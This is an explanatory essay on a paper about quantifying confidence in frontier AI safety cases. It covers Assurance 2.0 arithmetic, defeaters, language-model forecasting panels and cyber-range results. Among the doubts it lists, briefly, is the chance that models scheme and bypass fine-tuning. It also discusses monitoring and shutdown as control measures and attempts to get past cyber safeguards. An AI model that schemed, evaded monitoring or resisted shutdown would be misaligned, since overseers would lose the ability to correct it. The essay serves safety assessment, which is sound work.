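# Tuneer Mondal and co-authors on assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases

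## The paper's question and the method it tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in aviation, railways and offshore work also use it. More recently, it has been applied to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked with outside partners on sketches of safety cases for such models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included versions of the idea in their safety policies.

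A safety case is meant to establish one statement, its top-level claim. For AI, a typical claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The claim is either true or false, but the argument for it may have several layers and rest on test results, expert opinion and guesses about how people will behave. The executive or regulator who decides on deployment needs to know how confident to be in the claim.

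*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025) examines whether anyone can put a useful number on confidence in a safety case. Steve Barrett, Philip Fox, Joshua Krook, Tuneer Mondal, Simon Mylius and Alejandro Tlaie worked on it together in the AI Governance Taskforce, a programme of Arcadia Impact. They tried an existing method from safety engineering, Assurance 2.0, on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They also used a panel of language models to estimate probabilities and proposed a way to rank doubts by urgency. Their best-known number comes from a small piece of the argument, where 95% confidence in that piece required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts.

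According to the contribution statement, Mondal drafted section 7, which contains the probability calculations, and shared the drafting of the conclusions with the other five authors. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, gave review comments. The paper is therefore not a fully independent test of the method, though its results are unfavorable to the method.

### Inability arguments

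The safety case under study began as a template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024). It rests on an inability argument, that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with every safeguard removed. A developer whose model has that capability needs a different argument, such as a control argument, which relies on safeguards to prevent the harm, or a trustworthiness argument, which relies on the model to behave well consistently even though it could cause the harm.

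Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument because it was the simplest and best understood of these, and because developers already relied on it, often implicitly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of argument in its sketch.

The template splits cyber risk into conventional attacks and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists ways the model might help an attacker, starting with the least sophisticated. For example, it might let a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then gives the model practice hacking tasks as a proxy for real hacking and compares its scores with the apprentice's. If the model cannot manage the easy cases, it is unlikely to pose a risk in the harder ones.

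Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case if something new turns up, and a procedure for taking the model offline. Barrett and colleagues chose to study this branch. Although it is part of an inability argument, it is not about inability, and near the end of their paper they describe it as a control mechanism.

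Goemans and colleagues had noted that their claims were binary, and suggested that later researchers assign a probability to each one and propagate the probabilities up through the argument. They declined to set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk, saying that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. Barrett and colleagues followed the suggestion while that problem was still unsolved.

### Confidence is not the probability of harm

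Risk already includes a probability, so attaching another probability to a claim about risk can be confusing. Barrett and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish the two. The forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny. Such predictions have failed one time in 20, and if that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast." The 95% is not part of the forecast itself but describes the forecasting and the reasons behind it.

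A safety case argues for a claim such as "the probability of cyber harm above a stated sum is no more than 1%". Confidence is the degree of belief that the argument supports that claim. A confidence of 0.2 therefore means that the argument gives little reason to believe the claim, not that there is an 80% chance of disaster. The claim might still be true.

Barrett and colleagues write belief in the safety of the deployed system as a function, P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf), where P_c is the probability of safety that the claim asserts and P_conf is confidence in the supporting argument. They do not specify f, but the formula shows that a developer can either make a sweeping claim ("no cyber risk") and accept lower confidence in it, or make a weaker, numerical claim that the argument can support better.

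The analogy is limited because frontier AI safety cases have no track record comparable to a forecaster's. A forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's prediction came true, whereas the 95% in a safety case has to come mostly from judgement. Practitioners are wary of such numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and 13 took a negative view of numerical methods, while one took a positive view.

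### How Assurance 2.0 works

Assurance 2.0 introduces numbers late in the process. The analyst first builds a positive case, a chain of reasoning from evidence to the top-level claim, and then searches for defeaters, which are specific doubts about a claim, its evidence or a step of reasoning. Doubts that nobody can remove are recorded as residual doubts, and someone must assess and accept their risk before deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) bases confidence on the number and seriousness of the potential defeaters that analysts have considered and dealt with. The goal is a justification so well tested that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

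Barrett and colleagues write the positive case in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, evidence is data that supports them, and arguments are the steps that connect the two. Three kinds of argument matter here. Decomposition breaks a claim into smaller claims. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. Evidence incorporation connects a leaf claim, one at the bottom of the tree, directly to data. Most arguments also need a side-claim, a stated assumption without which the conclusion would not follow.

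The paper's running example shows why side-claims matter. Its main claim is that the developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI offline within 7 days. Barrett and colleagues built it by expanding the novel-attack branch of the template, and all its details are hypothetical. Three leaf claims support it:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
- The developer revises the safety case within 5 days of detection.
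- The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false.

One, five and one add up to exactly seven, so the conclusion follows only with a side-claim that the three activities happen in sequence and without delay between them. With the side-claim stated, the logic is simple. The three claims and the side-claim are joined with "and", and the conclusion is inferred from them. A reviewer can also see which assumption to challenge, since a weekend between detection and the start of the revision would break the argument.

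Each leaf claim has its own side-claim. For the shutdown claim, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test was representative of real conditions. The seven days matter because of a neighbouring part of the argument, where the premise is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of losses in the 7 days after its detection, and the conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack will not either. This step is a substitution, and it depends heavily on its side-claim.

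Evidence is rarely certain, so assessors using Assurance 2.0 judge whether it is weighty enough to treat the claim as true for the purposes of the logic. A high probability is not enough, because the assessor may have believed the claim before seeing any evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare P(C), the probability of the claim beforehand, with P(C|E), its probability given the evidence. The Eells measure is the difference, P(C|E) − P(C), and the Keynes measure is the logarithm of the ratio, log[P(C|E) / P(C)]. If a test result raises an assessor's probability to 0.95, the Eells measure is 0.05 if the assessor started at 0.90 and 0.55 if the assessor started at 0.40.

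A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone but expected if the claim is true. For the detection claim, Barrett and colleagues imagine one monitoring feed from dark-web chat groups and another from companies' security centres. The second feed adds more if it picks up attacks that the first misses. Experts have to supply all these figures, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no general threshold for how weighty the evidence must be.

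### Defeaters and residual doubts

Older templates, such as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), distinguished two kinds of defeater. Barrett and colleagues use three.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, if the developer had once taken a week to withdraw a faulty model, that would rebut the claim that it can shut a model down within a day.

An undermining defeater attacks the evidence for a claim. Barrett and colleagues treat D1 as this kind of defeater, one that casts doubt on the evidence for one-day detection. D1 is that past attacks, carried out without AI, stayed undetected for many weeks, and they cite the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware. The "undermining" label is debatable, since attacks that went undetected for weeks are also a fairly direct reason to think the detection claim is false.

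An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence rather than the evidence itself. D2 does this by pointing to signs that decision-makers under pressure to keep a system running do not follow shutdown procedures. Even if the emergency drill went perfectly, it may reveal little about what executives will do when a shutdown costs them money. In the notation, D2 attacks the side-claim that the test was representative. Goemans and colleagues had already listed a version of this doubt, along with the worry that harm might happen too quickly for monitoring to catch.

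Until someone investigates a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. If the doubt proves right, the analyst sustains the defeater and has to change the system or the argument. If not, the analyst refutes it and the argument stands.

D1 leads to the most awkward problem in the exercise. Barrett and colleagues think D1 is quite likely to prove right. To see what would follow, they assume that only a minor doubt remains, which is that monitoring would eventually catch a novel attack but perhaps not within a day. Assurance 2.0 then requires the assessor to judge how severe and how likely the harm from this residual risk is. But the template relied on monitoring because nobody can describe novel attacks in advance, so the assessor has to estimate the damage from something unknown, and the method offers no procedure for doing so. Barrett and colleagues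 expect, probably correctly, that the same circular problem will appear in safety cases for other AI harms.

### Cyber inability after December 2026

Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might be adequate for the models of their day, but they expected more capable models to need arguments from control or trustworthiness. The strongest models now need such arguments, at least for cyberattacks.

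The evidence is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 by GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, but no method. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

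The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, some Windows defences were off, and it was smaller and simpler than most corporate networks. A routing error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) likens their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test therefore does not establish that either model could get into a well-defended company unnoticed.

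An inability claim is about what a model can do without safeguards, so their absence from AISI's tests is no reason to discount the results. The other test conditions are no reason either, because the template's claim is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, including attacks on weak targets. AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, which is the subject of the template's claim, but an attacker who only has to state a goal is already getting most of the possible help.

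OpenAI does not claim inability either. Under its safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" cyber level by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both models. The security company Irregular had been more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a meaningful risk to real-world systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The findings need not conflict, because Zero Energy lacked much of a real company's defence.

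GPT-5.6 Sol's failure would only weakly support an inability claim about that model. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and it averaged 94% on simulated network attacks in Irregular's tests. Such evidence also goes out of date quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI took five months to build Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did. The models solved it the first time AISI used it.

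The remaining safety argument for these models rests on safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company watches higher-risk accounts more closely. Someone still has to judge how much confidence those measures deserve, and that now depends more on determined attackers and the developer's own conduct than on test scores. The seven-day example fits this situation better than the rest of the template because it never depended on the model being incapable. But its timetable looks generous, since a single copy of Astra, at its median pace, could work through Zero Energy ten times in seven days.

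## The calculation: from confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole

The seven-day claim has seven parts: three leaf claims, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. In the section that Mondal drafted, Barrett and colleagues give each part an illustrative probability and work upwards to one figure for the whole.

| Step | Leaf claim, given its evidence | Its side-claim |
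|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revision within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shutdown within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The joining side-claim gets 0.8. The two rules for combining these numbers come from Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*.

### The two rules

In a sound Assurance 2.0 argument, the subclaims and the side-claim together guarantee the parent claim. Both rules therefore treat confidence in a claim C, with subclaims S1 to Sn and side-claim W, as the probability that all of these are true at once:

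P(C) = P(W and S1 and … and Sn)

The product method multiplies the separate probabilities, P(W) × P(S1) × … × P(Sn). This is correct if the parts are independent, meaning that the truth of one gives no information about the others. In the example, detection comes to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, revision to 0.81 and shutdown to 0.56. Multiplying these three by 0.8 for the joining side-claim gives 0.17, which is rounded to 0.2 in the paper.

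The sum of doubts starts from failure. The parts do not all hold if at least one of them fails, and the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities of failure, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives a lower limit:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S1)) + … + (1 − P(Sn))]

The seven doubts in the example add up to 1.5, so the formula gives −0.5. A probability cannot be negative, so the lower limit is 0, and the calculation does not guarantee any confidence in the claim.

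### Why 95% overall needs 99.3% in each part

Neither result would persuade anyone to deploy a model, so Barrett and colleagues turned the calculation round and looked for the confidence that the parts would need for the whole to reach 95%. If every part has the same probability p, then:

- the sum of doubts gives 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929;
- the product gives p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.9927.

The rules give nearly the same result because the doubts are small. If each of n parts has doubt d, the product is (1 − d)^n, which equals the sum-of-doubts limit, 1 − nd, plus much smaller terms.

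An equal split keeps the highest confidence required of any one part as low as possible. Together, the parts can have only about 5 percentage points of doubt. If confidence in detection could reach only 97%, detection would account for three of those points, and the other six parts would each need about 99.7%.

A confidence of 99.3% means being wrong about once in 140 such judgements. Nobody has 140 past cases of executives deciding whether to shut down a profitable AI system, and Barrett and colleagues reasonably doubt that anyone could justify such a figure for any of the seven parts. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of the template. An argument with 100 parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach the same overall confidence. If each part stayed at 99.3%, the product would be about 50% and the sum-of-doubts limit would be 30%.

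### What the rules assume

Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum-of-doubts limit, like the product, assumes independent claims. The limit is Boole's inequality, which holds however the claims are related. The probability that at least one doubt proves right equals the sum of the doubts only when no two can prove right together. Two independent doubts of 0.1, for example, give a probability of 0.19 rather than 0.2, because there is a 0.01 probability that both prove right. Bloomfield and Rushby had already derived the limit correctly and noted that it needs only weak assumptions.

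The mistake changes none of the paper's figures, and correcting it strengthens one of them. Confidence of 99.29% in each of the seven parts guarantees at least 95% overall, however the parts are linked. But that much confidence may not be necessary. If the parts were so closely linked that they all held or all failed together, 95% in each would be enough. The confidence needed in each part lies between 95% and 99.3%, and the paper's figure is the right requirement only if the parts have little in common.

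The parts probably have a good deal in common. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget, a team and research findings. Such shared causes tend to make the parts succeed or fail together, which makes the probability that all of them hold higher than the product of their individual probabilities. The right answer can then be higher than either rule gives, although Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the two.

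With the original inputs and no assumption about independence, the probability that all seven parts hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. It cannot exceed 0.6 because that is the probability of the least likely part. The probability that the system is offline within seven days could still be higher, because that claim can be true even if some of the parts are false. For example, if detection took two days and revision three, the detection claim would be false, but the system could still be offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their equation treats the parts as both necessary and sufficient, although the argument makes them only sufficient.

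Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) later reworked this example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, where they defend the product without assuming independence. They argue that each step is already conditional on the one before, since the clock for revision starts at detection. The probability of all three steps is then exactly the probability of detection, times that of revision given detection, times that of shutdown given both. They get 21.8%, which is higher than the 17.4% in Mondal et al. only because they leave out the joining side-claim.

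This is only partly convincing. The revision claim covers the five days after detection, however long detection takes, but the calculation requires the probability of timely revision given that detection took no more than a day. A team that detects quickly may well revise quickly too. An assessor would have to estimate that conditional probability directly, and the paper's 0.9 was not meant as an estimate of it.

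### Why a more thorough case scores lower

Under either rule, adding a claim that is at all doubtful lowers the total confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report gives the example of a claim with three subclaims and a side-claim, each held with 99% confidence, for which the product is 96%. If four such claims support another claim, and so on upwards, confidence falls to 85%, then 52%, and then 7% at the fourth level, where the argument rests on 256 pieces of evidence or assumptions. The sum-of-doubts limit is zero by that level. The layout of the argument doesn't affect these results, because both rules depend only on the confidence assigned at the bottom level.

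This creates a bad incentive. A developer who never states an assumption has in effect given it a probability of 1, so developers can get a better score by being less candid. In the reworked example, omitting a single side-claim raised the figure from 17.4% to 21.8%.

Aviation engineers, by contrast, trust a longer argument more because each small step is easier to verify. Under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, the argument for less critical software can go straight from the code to the high-level requirements. More critical software needs an intermediate layer of detailed requirements, with more evidence and more steps. The calculation gives the longer argument higher confidence only if assessors give the smaller steps much higher confidence than the single large one.

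Bloomfield and Rushby also consider why aircraft have such a good safety record when calculations like these would give them low scores. Their explanation is that the rules leave out backup systems and the way a control system corrects small errors within a few cycles, and that assessors are more cautious beforehand than experience later justifies. That is plausible for aircraft, but a frontier AI developer has no comparable safety record to justify discounting a low score.

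### Other ways to combine the numbers

The simplest remedy is to adjust the result by hand. Assurance 2.0 lets an assessor multiply it by a factor f, or override it, to reflect a strong justification or a remaining doubt. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and make assessments harder to compare, and they want limits on them or at least written reasons. In the seven-day example, f would have to be about 5.5 to raise the product to 95%, which is so large that the assessor might as well choose the final figure directly.

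Bayesian networks model dependence directly. The analyst draws a graph of the factors that influence one another and supplies conditional probabilities for each. In an invented software-testing example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time. Much of this risk comes from the standard used to judge the test results. Requiring a specification that is easy to test cuts the figure to 13%. Simpler calculations can also reveal a weak part of an argument, but a network models its effect on the other parts more accurately. But somebody has to build the network by hand, because a safety case does not record which claims influence which.

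Dempster-Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance. An assessor might put 0.6 on "monitoring will detect the attack", 0.1 on "it will not", and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in detection is then 0.6, and its plausibility, the most that the evidence allows, is 0.9. Barrett and colleagues think this flexibility could help. Bloomfield and Rushby see no use for the theory in Assurance 2.0, partly because researchers have proposed many rules for combining evidence and have not agreed on one.

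A developer can also look for separate lines of argument. If two independent lines each give 80% confidence in the same claim, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so together they give 96% confidence. But if half of each line's doubt came from one common flaw, the combined figure would be only about 89%, and if all of it did, the second line would add nothing.

Separate lines help less with the seven-day claim because each can strengthen only a single step, and fast detection cannot make up for a failed shutdown. A second, independent monitoring system at 0.6 would raise the detection figure from 0.6 to 0.84, but the product for the whole claim would rise only from 0.17 to 0.24.

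By 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either original rule for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support their parent. Their example has three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the last | Product of conditional probabilities (0.9, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
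| Each covers an equal share of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| One covers all that the others cover | Highest figure | 0.90 |
| Independent lines of support | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt in the parent claim ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so the analyst's view of the argument's structure can matter far more than any of the inputs. The new method can also lower confidence when evidence is added. In another example, testing gives 95% confidence, a separate analysis gives 90%, and the two together give 99.5%. Multiplying by the 90% confidence in the side-claim that they are diverse enough reduces this to 89.5%, less than testing gave alone. Yet even if the two were not diverse at all, the method's rule for overlapping evidence would give 95%.

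The last remedy is to put the probability inside the claim, so that the developer can use a theory suited to the particular system instead of a generic rule. Confidence in the argument still matters, and the 2025 report includes a formula for combining the two:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

Here P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is correct, and R_not-ok is the risk if it is wrong. This formula is a candidate for the function f that Barrett and colleagues left undefined when they combined the claim with confidence in it. Suppose the claimed risk is 1%, confidence in the argument is 95%, and the risk would be 20% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 2%, and about half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. For novel cyberattacks, though, nobody knows what value to use for R_not-ok.

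### The critics and the reply

The most thorough criticism of such calculations predates Assurance 2.0. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods, most of them based on Bayesian networks or on Dempster-Shafer theory and its relatives. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, altered them, and found implausible results for nine of the methods. The other three had no worked example that they could use.

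Some methods could hide a serious gap. An argument with strong support for 19 subclaims and almost none for the twentieth could still score well, because the high scores outweighed the low one. Some results also depended on how the analyst divided the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. In a Bayesian network for a system with two hazards, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

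Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods worked in practice. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They called for further validation before anyone used such methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system. Their findings also count against two of the remedies above, Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory, because most of the methods that failed were based on them.

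Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 applies numbers only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. A subclaim with almost no support would fail that review before the calculation began. They call the example of the split subclaims contrived, because smaller pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence. In the hazard-list case, their method multiplies by confidence in the list, so confidence of 0.01% would bring the total close to zero.

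The reply works against the extreme examples but is weaker where a claim is doubtful yet plausible enough to pass review. It also rests on worked calculations rather than the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway wanted. The reply rules out the paper's own example too, because the seven-day argument has two unresolved defeaters and so, under a strict reading of Assurance 2.0, nobody should have calculated confidence in it. The results of 0 and 0.17 therefore illustrate the arithmetic, but not the method as its inventors intend it. This objection does not apply to the 99.3% result, because it is calculated from the target rather than from the illustrative inputs.

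Most of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed were wary of numerical methods too. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one practitioner who was positive had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. At most two of the 19 named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, so their wariness was not a judgment on it.

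Bloomfield and Rushby do not put much weight on the absolute numbers either. *Assurance 2.0* mostly advised against assigning numerical values and favoured "what if" experiments, and the 2022 report recommends the calculated figures chiefly for comparing arguments and for less critical systems. The seven-day example shows how such a comparison might work. Raising confidence in the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the product from 0.17 to 0.26, whereas raising confidence in the revision claim to 1 increases it only to 0.19, so effort is better directed at detection. The sum of doubts does not distinguish between the two changes, because its limit stays at zero in both cases.

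Barrett and colleagues agree that the numbers are most useful for comparisons. They think a completed version of the cyber safety case could easily score close to zero. An executive could not use such a score to make a decision, and a safety team could not use it to tell when it had done enough. They consider it more realistic for developers and regulators to aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them. They still recommend assessing confidence with techniques like those in Assurance 2.0, because they expect the process to produce better safety cases even when the final number is not credible.

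## The experiment: language models as a panel of forecasters

The seven-day example used made-up probabilities to show the arithmetic. A real safety case needs an estimate of P(C|E), the probability of a claim given its evidence, for every leaf claim. Some of these estimates are easy. If the claim is that a model scored below the apprentice in a hacking test, and the evidence is the test result, the claim follows from the evidence and the probability is 1. The shutdown claim is much harder to estimate, because it is a forecast of whether executives will take a profitable system offline within a day.

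### A high probability can rest on weak evidence

A successful emergency drill adds much more if it raises confidence in the shutdown claim from 50% to 95% than if the assessor was already at 90%. The Eells and Keynes measures described earlier both reflect this:

| Confidence before and after the evidence | Eells | Keynes (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
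| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.61 |

The measures can give conflicting results. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 scores very well on the Keynes measure because it makes the claim five times as likely, but the claim still has a 95% chance of being false. An assessor has to look at the final probability as well as the change.

An assessor can also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. A company that would act too slowly in a real crisis could still pass a drill. Suppose the chance of passing is 95% for a company that would shut the system down in time and 85% for one that would not. An assessor who was 80% confident before the drill should then be about 82% confident after it. The 0.8 that Barrett and colleagues assigned to the shutdown claim could therefore be almost entirely prior belief.

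### How the panel worked

Bloomfield and Rushby leave these probabilities to experts without describing how the experts should reach them. Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which panel members make estimates over repeated rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. They had neither the access nor the time to recruit human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Tlaie drafted this part of the paper.

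1. A script gave each instance one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. Ten of the roles therefore appeared twice.
2. Each instance read a description of a possible event and gave a probability from 0% to 100%.
3. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 percentage points, the panel stopped. Otherwise every instance received the other answers and a statistical summary, and estimated again, for up to five rounds.
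4. The final figure was a weighted average, in which an instance counted for more if its answers varied less from round to round.

Each instance's weight was the inverse of its standard deviation across rounds, so an instance with a standard deviation of 2 points counted four times as much as one with 8. Barrett and colleagues argue that this favours stable and credible contributions, but stability doesn't establish credibility, since a forecaster who ignores every good argument is also stable. An instance that never changes its answer would also get infinite weight, and a panel that agrees in the first round has no variation between rounds to measure. Barrett and colleagues do not explain how they handled either case.

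Mondal and co-authors set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 1.5 to get varied answers. The answers were too similar at 0 and useless at 2, but settings between 1 and 1.75 gave much the same results. Some of the panel's variety was therefore random noise rather than differences in knowledge or outlook.

### The test on Metaculus questions

GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023. Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had posted after 1 December 2023 and since resolved. They compared the panel's answers with the average human forecast just before each question closed.

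The panel was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme probabilities. Barrett and colleagues point out that the humans had an advantage, because they could sometimes draw on more than six months of later news.

That result is less impressive than it may seem, because calibration is not the same as accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one event from another. A second forecaster, who gives 90% to each event that happens and 10% to each that does not, is off by 10 points in calibration but far more useful. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second, where lower is better.

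Barrett and colleagues report no Brier score or other overall measure of accuracy alongside the calibration result, though they sorted the panel's forecasts into correct and incorrect. The panel may have done better only because it was more cautious. Their conclusion that language models "can predict certain events as well as or better than humans" is stronger than this evidence supports. The sample was also small. If the 100 questions fell into ten equal groups, chance alone could easily move the observed frequency in a group by 16 points.

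Forecasts were more likely to be wrong on questions where the instances disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.053). If this pattern holds up, an assessor could use it to decide which questions to send to human experts. The panel differed most from Metaculus on questions about politics and organisations, where outcomes depended on strategic decisions and fast-changing information. Whether a company will obey its own shutdown procedure is a similar question.

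### Eight doubts about the cyber template

Barrett and colleagues then ran the panel ten times to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would prove right.

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors' datasets undermine evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
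| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have a disincentive to shut systems down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 |
| Visibility of model enhancements is limited | 62% | 7 |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Taken at face value, these figures are very bad for the template. If the eight doubts were independent, there would be about a 1 in 3,700 chance that none of them was right. But Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts, and they wanted the estimates mainly to help decide which doubt to investigate first. The figures don't help much with that, because seven of the eight are within 11 points of one another and a single run could easily rank them differently.

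Barrett and colleagues treat the small variation between runs as a strength. It shows that the procedure is repeatable, which matters if a regulator wants to check a developer's figures. But it doesn't show that the panel's estimates are accurate, because a panel with a consistent bias would vary just as little.

Fifty copies of one model provide less information than 50 independent experts, because the copies learned from the same data and will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, the average of n panellists is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 50 panellists is about as precise as the average of two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for this panel, but it is unlikely to be small.

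Unlike a Metaculus question, the statement "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no closing date or outcome, and since some attacks surely do stay undisclosed, it is unclear what the 69% refers to. Even if the Metaculus result were beyond dispute, good calibration on news events would not automatically carry over to statements like this. The low figure for scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims or abilities, deserves particular caution because it came from a language model whose training data ended in October 2023 and so included no later experiments on the subject.

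Barrett and colleagues call their results preliminary and say more work is needed to find out whether language models forecast well on the questions that matter for cyber safety cases. For now, they expect developers to use human experts, either alone or with help from language models. If models help, they would supply estimates and reasons, and the panellists would add current information and their own judgement. This preference seems right given how little the experiment established.

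### Simulated experts against human ones

Barrett and Tlaie worked on a larger trial of the idea. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware against small companies, it compared nine human security experts with five simulated ones, all Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional backgrounds. Both groups estimated how much an AI that could solve a given test problem would help the attackers. The humans gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The simulated experts gave only one, because early trials had shown a second round made little difference.

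The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less from one expert to another than the humans' did. The simulated experts sometimes rated a more capable AI as less helpful to attackers, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

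This is fairly encouraging for leaf claims, which need only probabilities. It is less encouraging for residual doubts, because an assessor has to estimate the amount of harm they could cause. Agreement with the human panel also doesn't prove accuracy, because the humans were fallible. One of them gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline.

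In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate at a time, and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining results. Memory does not seem to explain this accuracy, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall results on one of the benchmarks without seeing the other agents' scores.

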